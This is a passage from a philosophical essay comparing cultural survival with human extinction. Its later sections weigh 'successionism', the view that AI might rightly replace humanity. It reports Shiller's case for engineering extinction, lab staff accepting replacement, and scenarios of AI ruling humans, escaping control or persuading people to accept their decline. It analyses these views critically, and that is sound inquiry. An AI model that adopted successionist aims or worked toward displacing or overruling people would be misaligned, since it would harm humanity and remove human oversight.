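Dickson's burden was much lighter than Horn-Miller's. She could keep her citizenship and her vote, and could serve on the council if she moved, while Horn-Miller faced losing her home because of her choice of partner. Courts have accepted restrictions more readily when the person affected kept a substantial place in the community, as Dickson and Kitok did. Taylor would have reason to welcome this pattern, since it resembles his distinction between fundamental rights and lesser ones. The case of Martinez's children does not fit the pattern, but the judges there left the restriction in place without approving it.

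### Whose interest the judges protected

None of these rulings clearly recognises a group's interest in survival as separate from its members' interests, although some of the judges' language suggests one. The facts of *Kitok* suggest that the committee used "the minority as a whole" to mean the individual members together, although the phrase could refer to the Sami as a single entity. If too many people keep reindeer on the same land, every herder suffers, so the law protected Kitok's fellow villagers against him. The committee also held that Kitok, as an individual, could not complain of a violation of his people's right to self-determination. It thus recognised a right that belongs to peoples, but had no procedure for a people to enforce it.

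In *Yoder*, the judges cared whether Amish communities would survive because Amish parents could not practise their religion without them. The majority said the parents would have lost if they had wanted to keep their children on the farm simply because they preferred an old way of life.

In *Mahe v. Alberta* (1990), the Supreme Court of Canada came closer to treating a culture's continuation as a goal in itself. French-speaking parents in Edmonton wanted to run their children's schools, and the judges gave them a share of control. The judges said the purpose of minority schooling rights was to preserve and promote Canada's two official languages and their cultures. But the constitution gives these rights to parents, and only where there are enough children to justify a school. If French-speaking parents in Edmonton lost interest, nobody would be left to claim the right, however much French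 had declined. The right is much like the joint right to a French radio station in Raz's account.

*Dickson* goes furthest in protecting a collective right, because the majority let it prevail over a member's claim to equality. The Vuntut Gwitchin First Nation has a constitution, a council and the power to make laws, so it meets Preda's condition for holding a right against its own members. But an entity can hold a right for its members' benefit, and the residence rule clearly benefits people in Old Crow, who want their councillors to live among them.

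A rule that helps the nation but none of its present or future citizens is unlikely to reach a court, because a council would have little reason to defend the rule if it could not name a citizen who benefits.

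## From cultures to humanity: whether the species counts beyond its members, 2001–2024

Philosophers who write about human extinction often ask whether a group's survival could matter even if it benefited nobody, because extinction would leave nobody to be worse off. They disagree over whether humanity's survival is good only for what individuals gain from it or also for its own sake, a question philosophers had already asked about cultures.

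When a culture disappears, its members' descendants usually live on in another, whereas human extinction would leave no descendants. That loss seems far greater, but it is also harder to say who suffers it, since people who are never born do not miss anything.

### Habermas and the ethics of the species

Habermas came to the subject through genetics, in a 2001 German book about what he called liberal eugenics, which would leave parents free to choose their children's genetic traits. In the English edition, *The Future of Human Nature* (Habermas 2003), he repeats his objection to preserving cultures, saying that "nature reserves" for them are "neither possible nor desirable". He thinks philosophers should normally leave people to work out for themselves what a good life is, but he makes an exception for technologies that could change how people understand themselves as human beings. These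 raise questions of "species ethics", on which he thinks philosophers have to take sides.

Habermas fears that a person whose parents chose her genes may stop seeing herself as the sole author of her life and as the equal of the people who designed her, because she could never have changed places with them. Suppose parents choose genes that favour musical talent, and their daughter would rather be an athlete. If they had only pushed her into piano lessons, she could have asked them why, argued, stopped practising, and later come to see her childhood differently. She can leave a genetic talent unused, but she cannot undo the choice, by argument or otherwise. Habermas accepts genetic treatment for severe diseases, since it is reasonable to assume that the future person would agree to it.

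The American philosophers Thomas Nagel and Thomas McCarthy asked why it should matter whether someone's genes come from chance or from another person's decision. Habermas replies that nobody is to blame for chance, but a designer takes on a responsibility that ought to belong to the child. He concedes that some kinds of upbringing, such as drilling a small child to become a tennis champion, are almost as hard to undo, and he thinks they deserve the same criticism. A first language is a milder case. The girl in Laval cannot choose to have grown up in another language, but she can learn English, campaign against the school rule, and speak whichever language she likes to her own children.

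Habermas may seem to do for humanity what he would not let Taylor do for Quebec, since he writes of a moral community that wants to "safeguard" its form of life. In *Ruptured formalism*, Kavoulakos argues that Habermas treats a product of history as a universal human trait. The idea that people are free and equal and owe one another reasons belongs to a particular modern tradition, and Habermas admits that cultures picture human beings in different ways. Kavoulakos concludes that if Habermas's morality rests on that tradition, much of his difference from critics such as Taylor disappears.

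This goes too far. Habermas refused to guarantee that later generations would give a particular answer, such as keeping French, but in the later book he wants to protect their ability to give an answer at all. *Jürgen Habermas' Ethics of the Species* likewise describes the self-understanding he defends as individuals seeing themselves as autonomous and equal, so it is something that members have and could lose. Still, Kavoulakos has found a real difficulty. Habermas argues that people should want to remain moral beings because life without moral feelings would not be worth living, and he calls this an ethical judgment, not a moral one. He is therefore limiting what later generations may become by relying on an idea of the good life that some of them might not share.

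Habermas does not give a reason for humanity to continue. If everyone stopped having children, nobody would grow up with designed genes, so nobody's autonomy would suffer from them. He mentions predictions that intelligent robots will drive out human beings, but only as an example of ideas that could weaken people's sense of themselves as responsible persons.

### What individuals lose

In 2017 the political philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argued that extinction can wrong only the people who live through it. She relied on contractualism, a theory associated with the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, on which an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Only individuals can reject a principle, and they must do so because of how it affects someone in their position. She considered four possible objections to extinction:

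- It would prevent millions of people from being born.
- It would end rational life and civilisation.
- It would cause existing people pain or early death.
- It would cause them psychological trauma.

She accepted only the last two. People who are never born have no position from which to object, and the end of civilisation does not in itself harm anyone in particular. On this view, a government that wiped out humanity in a nuclear war would terribly wrong billions of people, but only because of what it did to them. If everyone freely decided not to have children, and nobody suffered as a result, nobody would be wronged. Hartney draws the same kind of contrast between speakers who die in an epidemic and speakers whose grandchildren switch languages.

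Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that nothing in this kind of contractualism prevents it from giving weight to the interests of people who might have existed. Anyone who leaves those interests out therefore needs a separate argument. Counting them could make the loss from extinction much larger, because these possible people could vastly outnumber those alive now. But it would not give the species any standing of its own, because if possible people have a claim to be born, extinction is bad for them as individuals.

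In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Scheffler describes a different kind of loss, that of the "afterlife", by which he means the lives of other people after one's own death. He asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die. His second case comes from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which human beings have become infertile. Nobody dies early in that case, so any dismay at it cannot be about people being killed.

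Scheffler conjectures that many people in these situations would lose interest in much of what they now do. A cancer researcher whose work might produce a treatment in fifty years would have little reason to continue. He suspects that even reading novels and listening to music might seem less worthwhile. Yet people already know that they and everyone they love will die, and most carry on quite cheerfully. He concludes that, in some ways, the existence of future strangers matters more to people than their own survival does.

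The philosopher Susan Wolf doubted this in a reply in the same book. She thought people who knew they were the last generation could still find value in looking after one another and in the things they enjoyed, and that this could motivate them to live well. Nobody has been able to test the conjecture properly, and people would probably differ. A nurse might find her work as important as ever, while someone planting an oak wood might stop.

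Even if Scheffler is right, his argument can be read in two ways. The first appeals to members' interests. Living people gain something from having successors, as the founder of a French-language newspaper gains from knowing that it will outlast her. But a false belief in successors would seem to serve that interest equally well, since a mistaken researcher would work just as happily. The second appeals to people's concern for humanity itself. They would be dismayed at the infertility because they already cared about humanity's future, and not just about their own peace of mind. Scheffler's cases show how widespread this concern is, but not whether humanity deserves it.

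### Humanity as something to be kept

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, argues that the species counts beyond its members. He compares two reasons for wanting humanity to last. One is that more happy people would exist, and the other is that humanity has final value, which some philosophers had claimed for cultures.

Frick rejects the first reason because he shares a common intuition that creating a happy person does not in itself make the world better or worse. The British philosopher John Broome calls this the intuition of neutrality and thinks it has an unacceptable result. An example shows the problem, using invented numbers for how well each person's life goes. Ana and Ben exist whatever happens, and Carla may or may not be born.

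| | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 5 | 5 | Never born |
| World 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| World 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

According to the intuition, World 2 is neither better nor worse than World 1, because the only change is that Carla exists. World 3 is better than World 2, since the same three people exist and Carla gains more than Ana loses. If World 3 were worse than World 1, World 2 would be worse than World 1 too, which contradicts the intuition. So World 3 cannot be worse than World 1, even though Ana is worse off and Ben is no better off. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because Carla's existence, which was supposed to be neutral, cancels out Ana's loss.

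Frick replies that defenders of the intuition need not claim that neutral additions leave other gains and losses unaffected. In his view, a person's well-being matters only if that person exists. If Carla is born, there is reason to make her life go well, but the happiness she would have is no reason to create her.

The remaining possibility is that humanity has final value. Frick thinks humanity is special because of its capacities for language, reason, morality, art and science, and its sense of history. People respond properly to something of final value by cherishing and protecting it, which does not require producing as much of it as possible. In a note to *On the survival of humanity*, he says this response includes wanting the thing to survive if it can last with proper care, as persons, objects, species and languages can but a concert cannot. If his argument works for humanity, it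 should therefore also work for French. However, he takes no position on how weighty the reasons to preserve such things are or exactly what they require. His argument could give Quebec's government a reason to sustain French, but it would not show that this reason outweighs parents' wishes.

Frick's view also suggests a better test of final value than Sylvan's last person on earth. The test compares two futures in which a trillion people live equally good lives. In the first, they all live within a few centuries, and humanity then dies out painlessly. In the second, they are spread over a million years. Individuals gain the same total in both futures, so anyone who prefers the second seems to value humanity's continuation for its own sake. Many people would prefer it, though a strict value individualist could consistently call the two equally good.

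Survival in this sense requires more than the continued birth of new people. Frick imagines a series of human generations, each of which starts from scratch and never learns that an earlier one existed. He says the species would survive but much of what we mean by humanity would be lost. This is the reverse of Appiah's case, in which hired islanders had a culture's customs but were not descended from its members. If both cases seem to lack something important, then part of what people value in a culture, and in humanity, is that one generation hands things on to the next.

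The political philosopher G. A. Cohen gave another reason to keep what exists. In an essay circulated in 2004 and published after his death, he defended a bias in favour of existing valuable things. He argued that someone who values a thing does not treat it merely as a container for value. On this view, a museum should not melt down a good bronze to cast a slightly better one, even though the world would then contain more beauty. Cohen thought other considerations could outweigh this bias, and he did not extend it to injustices.

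On his view, defenders of cultures could say that a new culture in northern Australia would not make up for the loss of French-speaking Quebec, because French-speaking Quebec already exists. This would also explain why hardly anyone feels obliged to invent new cultures. But a bronze is easier to conserve, because it lasts if people leave it alone. Human beings and French speakers die, so conserving humanity or French requires people willing to raise more of them.

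Defenders of humanity's final value must also address its cruelty. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, mentions the philosopher Todd May's argument that human extinction might be morally desirable because people torment so many animals and seem so likely to continue. Sparta posed a similar problem for the final value of cultures. But humanity could stop factory farming and still be humanity, whereas Sparta could not have given up its helots and remained Sparta. May's argument is therefore better as a criticism of how people behave than as a denial that humanity has value.

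### Loyalty to one's own kind

The British philosopher Bernard Williams thought people could give humanity special importance without believing that it is cosmically important. In "The Human Prejudice", published in 2006, he answered philosophers who compare favouring human beings with racism. He agreed that human beings have no importance from a cosmic point of view, but denied that there is any such point of view. He thought human beings' importance to one another was enough to give them reasons to favour their own species.

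Williams imagines wise and benevolent aliens who take over the earth and conclude, after a fair assessment, that the world would be better without us. A person who believed in impartial value might feel bound to help the aliens. Williams thinks the natural question to ask that person is "Which side are you on?"

A racist can also say that his own kind is important to him. Williams replied that people rarely give "because he's white" openly as a reason. Racists usually add false claims about what other people are like, and their prejudice loses its justification when those claims are refuted. "Because she's a human being" does not depend on such claims. But this reply is less useful against the aliens, who may hold no false beliefs about us.

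Williams's view resembles the reading of Taylor on which survival matters because members want it. Such loyalty gives people a reason to defend humanity for as long as they feel it, but it does not show that a later generation that had lost the feeling would be making a mistake. Unlike final value, loyalty explains why it might matter to us that human beings in particular write the music and make the discoveries.

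### What has to survive

In 2024 Finneron-Burns returned to the subject and asked what philosophers mean by humanity. The obvious answer is all living human beings, or the species *Homo sapiens*. *‘Humanity’* tests this answer with three cases in which members of the species survive.

In the first case, a catastrophe leaves one man and one woman, who can feed themselves but cannot rebuild the population. In the second, a virus destroys everyone's ability to reason, so nobody can use complex language, make art or do science. In the third, every human leads a wretched life, perhaps under a worldwide tyranny. She suspects that most people who worry about extinction would find little comfort in the species' survival in these cases, and infers that they care about something else.

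Finneron-Burns also notices that writers on extinction often treat humanity as a kind of corporate entity, separate from the people who make it up. The Australian philosopher Toby Ord, for example, writes that human cooperation formed "something greater than ourselves", and that extinction would destroy "our potential". She observes that her own potential is perhaps to live another forty years, probably without making any great discoveries. Ord's "our" must therefore refer to something that outlasts individual people.

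This view is close to the view of a people as a single thing with a life of its own, and it has the same weakness. Humanity has no council or legislature, so by List and Pettit's test it is no more an agent than the speakers of French are. It can still be more than a list of people. Finneron-Burns compares it to a forest, which continues only if new trees replace the old ones, though nobody needs to plant more forests. A forest can last for centuries and be well worth protecting without having aims.

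One could instead define humanity by what people can do, such as reason, create and flourish. Then humanity might continue without any human beings, in machines that did these things. The philosopher Nick Bostrom accepts this because he defines humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth. Ord would also include any new kind of moral agent that humans brought into existence. Finneron-Burns thinks such writers are not really concerned about human beings. She proposes that humanity consists of human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. By this definition, humanity would end in all three of her cases and also if machines replaced us.

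She recognises that she has to explain why bodies matter, and suggests that Williams's point about kinship could explain it. Scheffler's examples also give some support, since a cure for cancer is useful only to beings who can get cancer, and a novel about growing old is probably written for readers who will. But many human projects, such as mathematics, do not depend on bodies in this way. Her definition also apparently implies that if a tyranny made everyone miserable for a century and then fell, humanity would have gone extinct and come back. It seems more natural to say that humanity survived but lived badly, as we would say of a people under occupation.

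Finneron-Burns ends by noting that the good of humanity can conflict with the good of individual human beings. To limit climate change, for example, people could cut their consumption so drastically that they suffered, while humanity lasted longer as a result. But later people would presumably benefit, so the conflict may simply be between present and future individuals rather than between individuals and humanity. McDonald's French-speaking town has a similar conflict between children and grandparents. The two futures with a trillion people isolate the issue better. If every life were slightly worse in the longer future, anyone who still chose it would be putting humanity ahead of all its members.

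Mogensen imagines a distant future with no human organisms but billions of minds running on computers, which began as scans of human brains and still have a psychology and a virtual body much like ours. He argues that whether humanity has survived depends on why we care about its survival, and he does not think there is one correct definition. Someone who wants to conserve an existing valuable thing, as Cohen and Frick do, will naturally count only beings who resemble present people in mind and body, which excludes radically alien descendants.

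Someone else may care mainly about which values govern the future. This person would not want present values frozen, since they are surely mistaken in some ways. On this view, strange descendants would count as human if their values had developed from ours through changes we could endorse. This applies Kymlicka's distinction between a culture's existence and its character to humanity as a whole. It faces the same difficulty, because people must decide which changes are acceptable, and each generation will judge by values that earlier changes have given it.

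| What has to continue | Would scanned minds that live much as we do count? | Would radically alien descendants count? |
|---|---|---|
| The species *Homo sapiens* | No | No, once they are a different species |
| Intelligent life from earth | Yes | Yes, if they are intelligent |
| Human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing | No | No, if they no longer have human bodies |
| Beings like present people in mind and body | Possibly, since only their bodies differ | No |
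| Values that develop in ways we could endorse | Yes, if theirs did | Yes, if theirs did |

Mogensen adds that the choice of definition matters less for the near future, because the end of *Homo sapiens* in that period would probably be the end of humanity on any plausible account. That holds for a pandemic that kills everyone, but not if human beings die out and leave behind machines that can reason, make art and perhaps enjoy their lives, because the definitions disagree about that case.

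## How each position would judge humanity's replacement by AI, 2017–2026

Successionism is the view, held by a few philosophers and technologists, that it would be acceptable or good for humans to die out and be replaced by AI if the AI were worthy.

### Shiller's case for stepping aside

Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) begins by assuming that people will be able to build minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness. It also assumes that people will be able to leave out much of what makes human lives go badly, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody can satisfy.

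He adds the principle that if we can greatly improve the well-being of future generations with comparatively little sacrifice, we should do so, even if this changes who those people are. The last clause is needed because large policies affect who is born. If governments let the climate warm for another century, people will move to different places, meet different partners and have different children. Those who suffer from the heat would not have existed under another policy, so they cannot complain that it made them worse off. Most people still think the policy would be wrong.

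Shiller infers that we have duties about how well future people live, whoever they turn out to be. He argues that a duty not to make the future worse is hard to separate from a duty to make it better. When each policy produces different people, no particular person gains or loses, and the only difference is how well off those people are.

Because land, energy and labour are limited, Shiller thinks that once artificial beings can live much better lives than ours and use these resources more efficiently, we should make the next generation artificial and "engineer the extinction of the human race". Each generation could be smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have artificial company. He does not propose killing anyone or forcing the change on people who oppose it. He accepts that people may have a right to choose natural children, and leaves open whether it would be wrong to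 keep humanity going.

Shiller expects that creating artificial beings from scratch would be easier than improving human beings, and improved humans would still need food and space. He answers the objection that human beings add to the world's diversity by saying that artificial beings could be more varied than we are, and that a token number of humans could live on in small communities.

Shiller's principle has an awkward result for cultures. In McDonald's French-speaking town in Manitoba, the children would earn more if schooled in English. If they and their descendants would also have much better lives, and the older residents would lose little, the principle would favour letting the community's French disappear. Defenders of minority cultures do not usually think a culture must offer the best available lives to deserve a future, and they could say the same about humanity.

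Shiller asks what is valuable in us that nothing else could replace. Cohen would have rejected this test, because someone who values an existing thing does not give it up whenever a better one becomes available. Shiller compares attachment to our own species with bias in favour of one's own sex or race. But his argument does not show that every attachment to an existing thing is a bias, and people do not usually regard attachment to a language or a family as one.

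### Worthy successors and their critics

Similar ideas have gained a following among people who work on AI. Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium held at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Its organiser, the AI market researcher Dan Faggella, calls its subject the "worthy successor". A report on an earlier event in San Francisco, reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, says he defines this as an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would gladly let it determine the future of life instead of humanity.

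At a New York event attended by staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that may not be the best one to carry it. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a large AI company told Samuel that he could accept human extinction, because AI systems had learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them.

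Some prominent people have made similar remarks. Richard Sutton, who won computing's highest award in 2025, told a journalist that AIs are like children and that he saw nothing sacred in human DNA, according to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. In October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main system. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many readers took Musk to mean that AI should replace us, though the comparison doesn't specify what would happen to humans after the handover. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, quoted in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, thinks few people hold successionist views but those who do are very influential.

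In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit (2025) tries to explain why such views spread. People who build AI often know the arguments that it could escape human control, but they also want to think of themselves as good. Others are sad at the thought that machines will outdo them at everything they care about. Kulveit argues that beliefs that relieve this discomfort tend to spread whether or not they are true. Believing that replacement is progress lets builders see themselves as heroes and makes the loss seem like a step forward.

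This may explain why the idea is popular, but it cannot show that the idea is false. One could explain belief in the final value of cultures in much the same way, as a comfort to people whose language is declining. Kulveit also rejects successionism because he thinks replacement would require force or trickery, since most people want their children to inherit the future, and because he denies that people alive now have the right to choose extinction for everyone who might come later.

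Samuel replies that value is always value to someone, and that human beings are valuable to themselves. Like Williams's loyalty to his own kind, this gives people a reason to resist replacement only as long as they care about humanity. Samuel also agrees with the successionists that "human" has never been a fixed category, so she does not think defending people exactly as they are now is enough.

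### Six positions and four futures

The table applies six positions from the debate over cultures and humanity to four possible futures. "Stated" marks a view the author expressed, either about humanity or the closest case he discussed. Every other entry is an inference from his arguments, and he might not accept it.

| | AI kills humanity | People freely stop having children, and AI inherits their culture | People merge with machines over generations | A small human population lives on under protection |
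|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kymlicka | Wrong | Permissible, if the last people keep the society they depend on | Permissible, if people choose it and can decline | Acceptable only with self-government and freedom to leave |
| Taylor | Wrong | A society may try to prevent it, but not by force | A society may discourage it, within the same limits | Survival of a poor kind, unless people still shape their own society |
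| Habermas | Wrong | Permissible, if no generation binds the next | Wrong where one generation designs the next (stated for genes) | Objectionable as a "nature reserve" (stated for cultures) |
| Appiah | Wrong | Permissible, though the culture may not have survived | Permissible, if each generation keeps its autonomy | Depends on whether people can change their way of life or leave it |
| Patten | Wrong | Not unjust, if people choose under fair conditions | Not unjust on the same terms, and the culture continues if people still form newcomers | Fair only if people get a proper share of resources and recognition |
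| Frick | Wrong, and also a loss of final value | A loss of final value (stated), even if nobody is wronged | Depends on how much of humanity remains | Worth having if humanity flourishes, not if it "grimly soldiers on" (stated) |

### If AI killed everyone

Under all six positions, it would be wrong for AI to kill humanity, however worthy the AI was. The victims would lose their lives, and with them every right and opportunity these theorists want to protect. Shiller would object too, since he rules out forcing replacement on people.

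The positions differ over whether anything would be lost beyond what the victims lose. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) divides views of extinction into three groups. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of how it happens and what it does to the people who go through it. On further-loss views, it is also bad because of what no longer exists afterwards. Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if humanity were gone, though they can still condemn extinction by mass killing.

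Kymlicka's and Patten's arguments about culture fit an equivalence view, because they start from what people need or can fairly claim. Frick holds a further-loss view. Taylor's position could support either view. Extinction frustrates the victims' hopes if survival matters because people aspire to it, but the end of a culture is a further loss if its continuation is a good in itself.

### If people stopped having children

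The disagreement matters more when nobody dies early. Suppose couples have about one child on average, so that a population of 8 billion halves every thirty years. This is plausible, since South Korea's fertility rate fell below one child per woman in 2018. After 300 years there would be about 8 million people, and after 600 years fewer than 8,000. The last of them would die roughly a thousand years from now.

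Kymlicka's argument would support protecting the people who live through this decline, because they would need others who spoke their language and shared their way of life, as the woman in Rimouski does. But it would not require anyone to have a child, and it gives no reason to create another generation that would need a human culture.

The reason people were having so few children would also matter. Shiller expects that the resources a human family uses could support artificial beings more efficiently. If so, the owners of AI systems could outbid families for land and energy, much as the passengers from Kymlicka's large ship outbid those from the small one. A couple who wanted three children but could afford only one would not be freely choosing humanity's decline. On Kymlicka's view, they could claim an external protection, such as land that nobody may buy for data centres. Patten would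 ask whether they had a fair opportunity to raise a family.

People's opinions might also change. Another essay by Kulveit, *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, takes its title from a disaster in southern Africa in 1856–57, when many Xhosa killed their cattle because of a prophecy and tens of thousands starved. He predicts that a gradual loss of human power will probably feel fine to those who live through it, because their culture will explain why it is good. The girl in Laval raises the same problem. If AI systems have taught people to think well of their own disappearance, their contentment is weak evidence that it is good. But people who want children because their parents and schools taught them to value family life are in a similar position, so influence alone doesn't make a choice unfree. It would matter more whether people could hear the opposing case and act on it.

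### What a society could do to survive

Under Taylor's argument, a society could treat human survival as a common goal. Its government could pay generous child allowances, build family housing, and teach children that they belong to a long human history they may want to continue. It could also forbid companies to build artificial successors. The ban would restrict companies, but it does not seem to violate rights to life, liberty, due process, free speech or religious practice, so on Taylor's terms a strong enough reason could justify it.

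On Taylor's view, a state could not force people to have children. Quebec's school rule determines which public school a child may attend, while forcing a woman to bear children would take away control of her body, which surely infringes a liberty that Taylor counts as fundamental. Romania's communist government came close to such a policy when it banned most abortions in 1966 to raise the birth rate. Births nearly doubled the next year but soon fell again as women found ways around the law. Thousands of women died from illegal abortions before the ban ended in 1989.

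A society that kept to Taylor's limits might therefore fail to survive. If nearly everyone refused to have children despite every encouragement, it would have to accept the end of humanity. Taylor's list of fundamental rights makes no exception for emergencies. One might argue for an exception when humanity's survival is at stake, because survival is then worth more than any right, but this would be dangerous, since a government could claim that humanity was at risk long before that was true.

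At present such a government would have public opinion on its side. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a Blue Rose Research poll of just over 2,000 Americans, in which respondents did not view the futures Silicon Valley calls utopias positively. This suggests that many people would reject a future designed around AI, though the poll was not a vote on extinction. If this opposition faded, Taylor would need the claim that humanity's continuation is good in itself, the same claim he left undeveloped in the case of Quebec.

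### Whether later generations could still say no

An irreversible replacement fails Habermas's test, because nobody who came later could reject it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They add that people must be able to reset their goals, and that a group loses this ability completely if it no longer exists.

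The slow decline is harder to judge by Habermas's test, because he worried about people who grow up under a decision they cannot contest. The 8,000 people alive after 600 years could still have larger families and begin to rebuild the population, so their great-grandparents would not have taken this choice from them. The decision becomes final only when the last people are too old to have children, and by then there is no younger generation for it to bind. A last generation that knowingly chooses to be the last is therefore not clearly wrong by this test.

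It does condemn decisions that earlier generations might make before humanity is replaced. Suppose that in 2150, people transfer most land, energy and lawmaking to AI systems under terms that no human majority can revoke. Centuries later, a young couple want a large family but cannot get a place to raise it, because an earlier generation made a decision that they cannot reverse.

By Habermas's reasoning, a state can no more guarantee a humane extinction than it can guarantee the survival of French, which is a problem for Shiller's plan. "Engineering" extinction over many generations depends on people who do not exist yet to carry it out. Those who start the plan cannot promise that it will succeed if each generation stays free to abandon it, and removing that freedom would impose the change on later people against their will.

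### Heirs without human ancestors

Successionists often say that humanity would not really be lost, because AI would carry on its culture. That scenario resembles Appiah's island of hired French speakers. If only biological descendants could carry on a culture, AI systems would not qualify, but neither would the girl from Bogotá who grows up in Montreal.

Patten's test depends on who shaped the newcomers. People train AI systems on an enormous amount of human writing and correct the systems' answers. In this respect the systems are closer to the girl from Bogotá than to islanders who merely learn a set of customs for pay. But Patten did not devise his test for machines, and being trained on a society's books is not obviously the same as growing up in it.

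The philosopher John Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that artificial beings could count as our successors. He begins from Scheffler's idea that our lives have meaning partly because others will live after us, but replaces Scheffler's human beings with "human-like" ones. These beings would perceive the world much as we do, share many of our values and pursue similar plans, but would be less vulnerable to disease and infirmity. Because they would be harder to wipe out, Danaher thinks creating them may be a more reliable way than having children to ensure that someone lives after us. His argument concerns the meaning of our own lives, and he does not conclude that we have an overriding duty to create such beings.

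If Danaher is right, replacement might harm people less than Scheffler's examples suggest. But the toughness that makes Danaher's AI heirs reliable would also leave them with no use for a cure for cancer, and the culture they inherited would be largely about humans.

The chain of formation could also break if AI systems design their own successors, a prospect Teslo (2026) describes in *Handing over humanity*. Humans would then no longer control how newcomers are formed. On Patten's test, the culture would still continue if the earlier AI systems were members of it, but not if they were only its tools. His test cannot settle which they are, because applying it requires already knowing who the existing members are.

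### Merging with machines

Many people who reject successionism still hope that something else will replace human beings. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the label hides this. According to Torres, much of Silicon Valley wants "posthumans" to take over, but wants them to be people living now, transformed by merging with machines or uploading their minds to computers.

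Merging with AI would avoid the sudden break of being replaced by separate AI heirs. One generation might use implants to treat paralysis, the next to improve memory, and a later one to do most of its thinking. If people chose each step, Kymlicka might treat the result as a change in humanity's character, like the Quiet Revolution in Quebec. But the Machiguenga family that moved to Boca Manu also chose each step. Patten would ask who was shaping the children. If an implant's software determined what a child noticed and remembered, the company that wrote it would partly control her upbringing.

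Habermas would distinguish an adult who chooses an implant from a child whose parents had one installed before she could object. The child's case resembles the genetic design that Habermas criticised in 2001, unless the device treats a serious illness or she can later have it removed. Samuel says Pope Leo and others draw a similar line, since they would use technology to cure people but not to augment them. She doubts that this line can guide us for long, because people have always changed themselves, even through farming and diet.

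Competition could make refusal difficult. If nearly every employer required an implant, a person could legally refuse one but would have little chance of getting a job. Appiah would have reason to see this as a threat to autonomy, and Patten as a denial of fair opportunity. A biologist at the symposium told Samuel that only a select group would make the transition. On most of the six views, the merger would be much harder to defend if the people left out had no decent life open to them.

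Frick's verdict depends on what has final value. A merged population might have more of the capacities that he thinks make humanity special. But his reason for caring about humanity is also a reason to conserve something that already exists. A slow change that kept people's memories, relationships and sense of history would fit that reason better than a rapid one that discarded them, even if both produced the same capacities.

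### A protected remnant

Shiller's token communities would keep the species alive, so this future is not strictly replacement. Many people may still imagine a good outcome this way. An employee of a large AI lab told Teslo that he expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently, which he did not prefer but thought much better than everyone dying. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, criticises the writer Scott Alexander's related view that people should simply ask a superintelligence with godlike wisdom and benevolence to arrange the universe as it saw fit.

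Habermas's phrase "nature reserves" fits this future better than it fits Quebec, where French speakers govern a province, publish newspapers and argue with one another about what to become. People in a reserve might be healthy and happy while AI systems decided how many of them there should be and which customs were worth keeping. They could perhaps reject their own traditions, but they could not reject the arrangement under which they lived.

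Kymlicka would probably treat the remaining humans as a national minority, with claims to land that AI systems could not buy, institutions of their own, and a veto over decisions that deeply affected them. He would also oppose internal restrictions, so those guarding the group's culture could not preserve its authenticity by forbidding members to merge with machines.

A rule of equal shares would give the remaining humans less protection. If a million people lived among a billion AI systems with equal claims, they would receive about a thousandth of public resources. In a very rich civilisation, that might pay for excellent schools and hospitals. But they would also have only about a thousandth of the votes, so they would lose on any question that divided humans from AI. Quebec's legislature can defend French partly because French speakers are a majority in the province and Canada's constitution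 gives the province powers of its own. The remaining humans would have no such security unless the AI systems chose to respect it.

Frick's stated view supports preserving a remnant of humanity only if humanity would still be flourishing. A few thousand contented people might not count as flourishing if they had nothing important left to discover or decide.

### Where the comparison with cultures fails

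If French disappeared from Quebec, the great-grandchildren of today's French speakers could still live happily in English. People facing replacement by AI could not be reassured in this way, because they would have no great-grandchildren. Any happiness would belong to the AI systems, if they are capable of it.

Nobody doubts that people who adopt a new culture have experiences and interests, but it is uncertain whether AI successors would, and Shiller admits that it is reasonable to think we may never know. If the successors feel nothing, a value individualist would judge that nothing in their world mattered, however active it was. If they do feel, their interests count, and a value individualist might even favour them over us.

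Having feelings would not necessarily make AI successors members of our culture. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander says he would be more willing to accept them if they were clearly distinct individuals, and he also considers whether they would have art, philosophy and curiosity. A convert to a culture joins people who can accept her, argue with her and be changed by her. The last humans could do this with AI systems for a while, but once those humans were gone, there would be no human society to join. The systems might preserve every book in French and English but, like a library, not live by any of them.

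A culture's decline can also leave people who regret it and are able to revive the culture. Hebrew became an everyday spoken language again after many centuries of use mainly in prayer and study. A reader of Kulveit's essay points out that there are now more than nine million Xhosa, despite the disaster its title refers to. After replacement by AI, no humans would be left to revive anything. AI systems might be able to recreate people from stored DNA, but they would have to choose to, and the new people would have no human parents to bring them up.

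These differences make replacement harder to justify than the loss of a culture, and make the arguments about Quebec a less useful guide. Kymlicka and Patten explain what a society owes to members who live through a change. They could assume that other people would come afterwards, with claims of their own, whichever language those people spoke.
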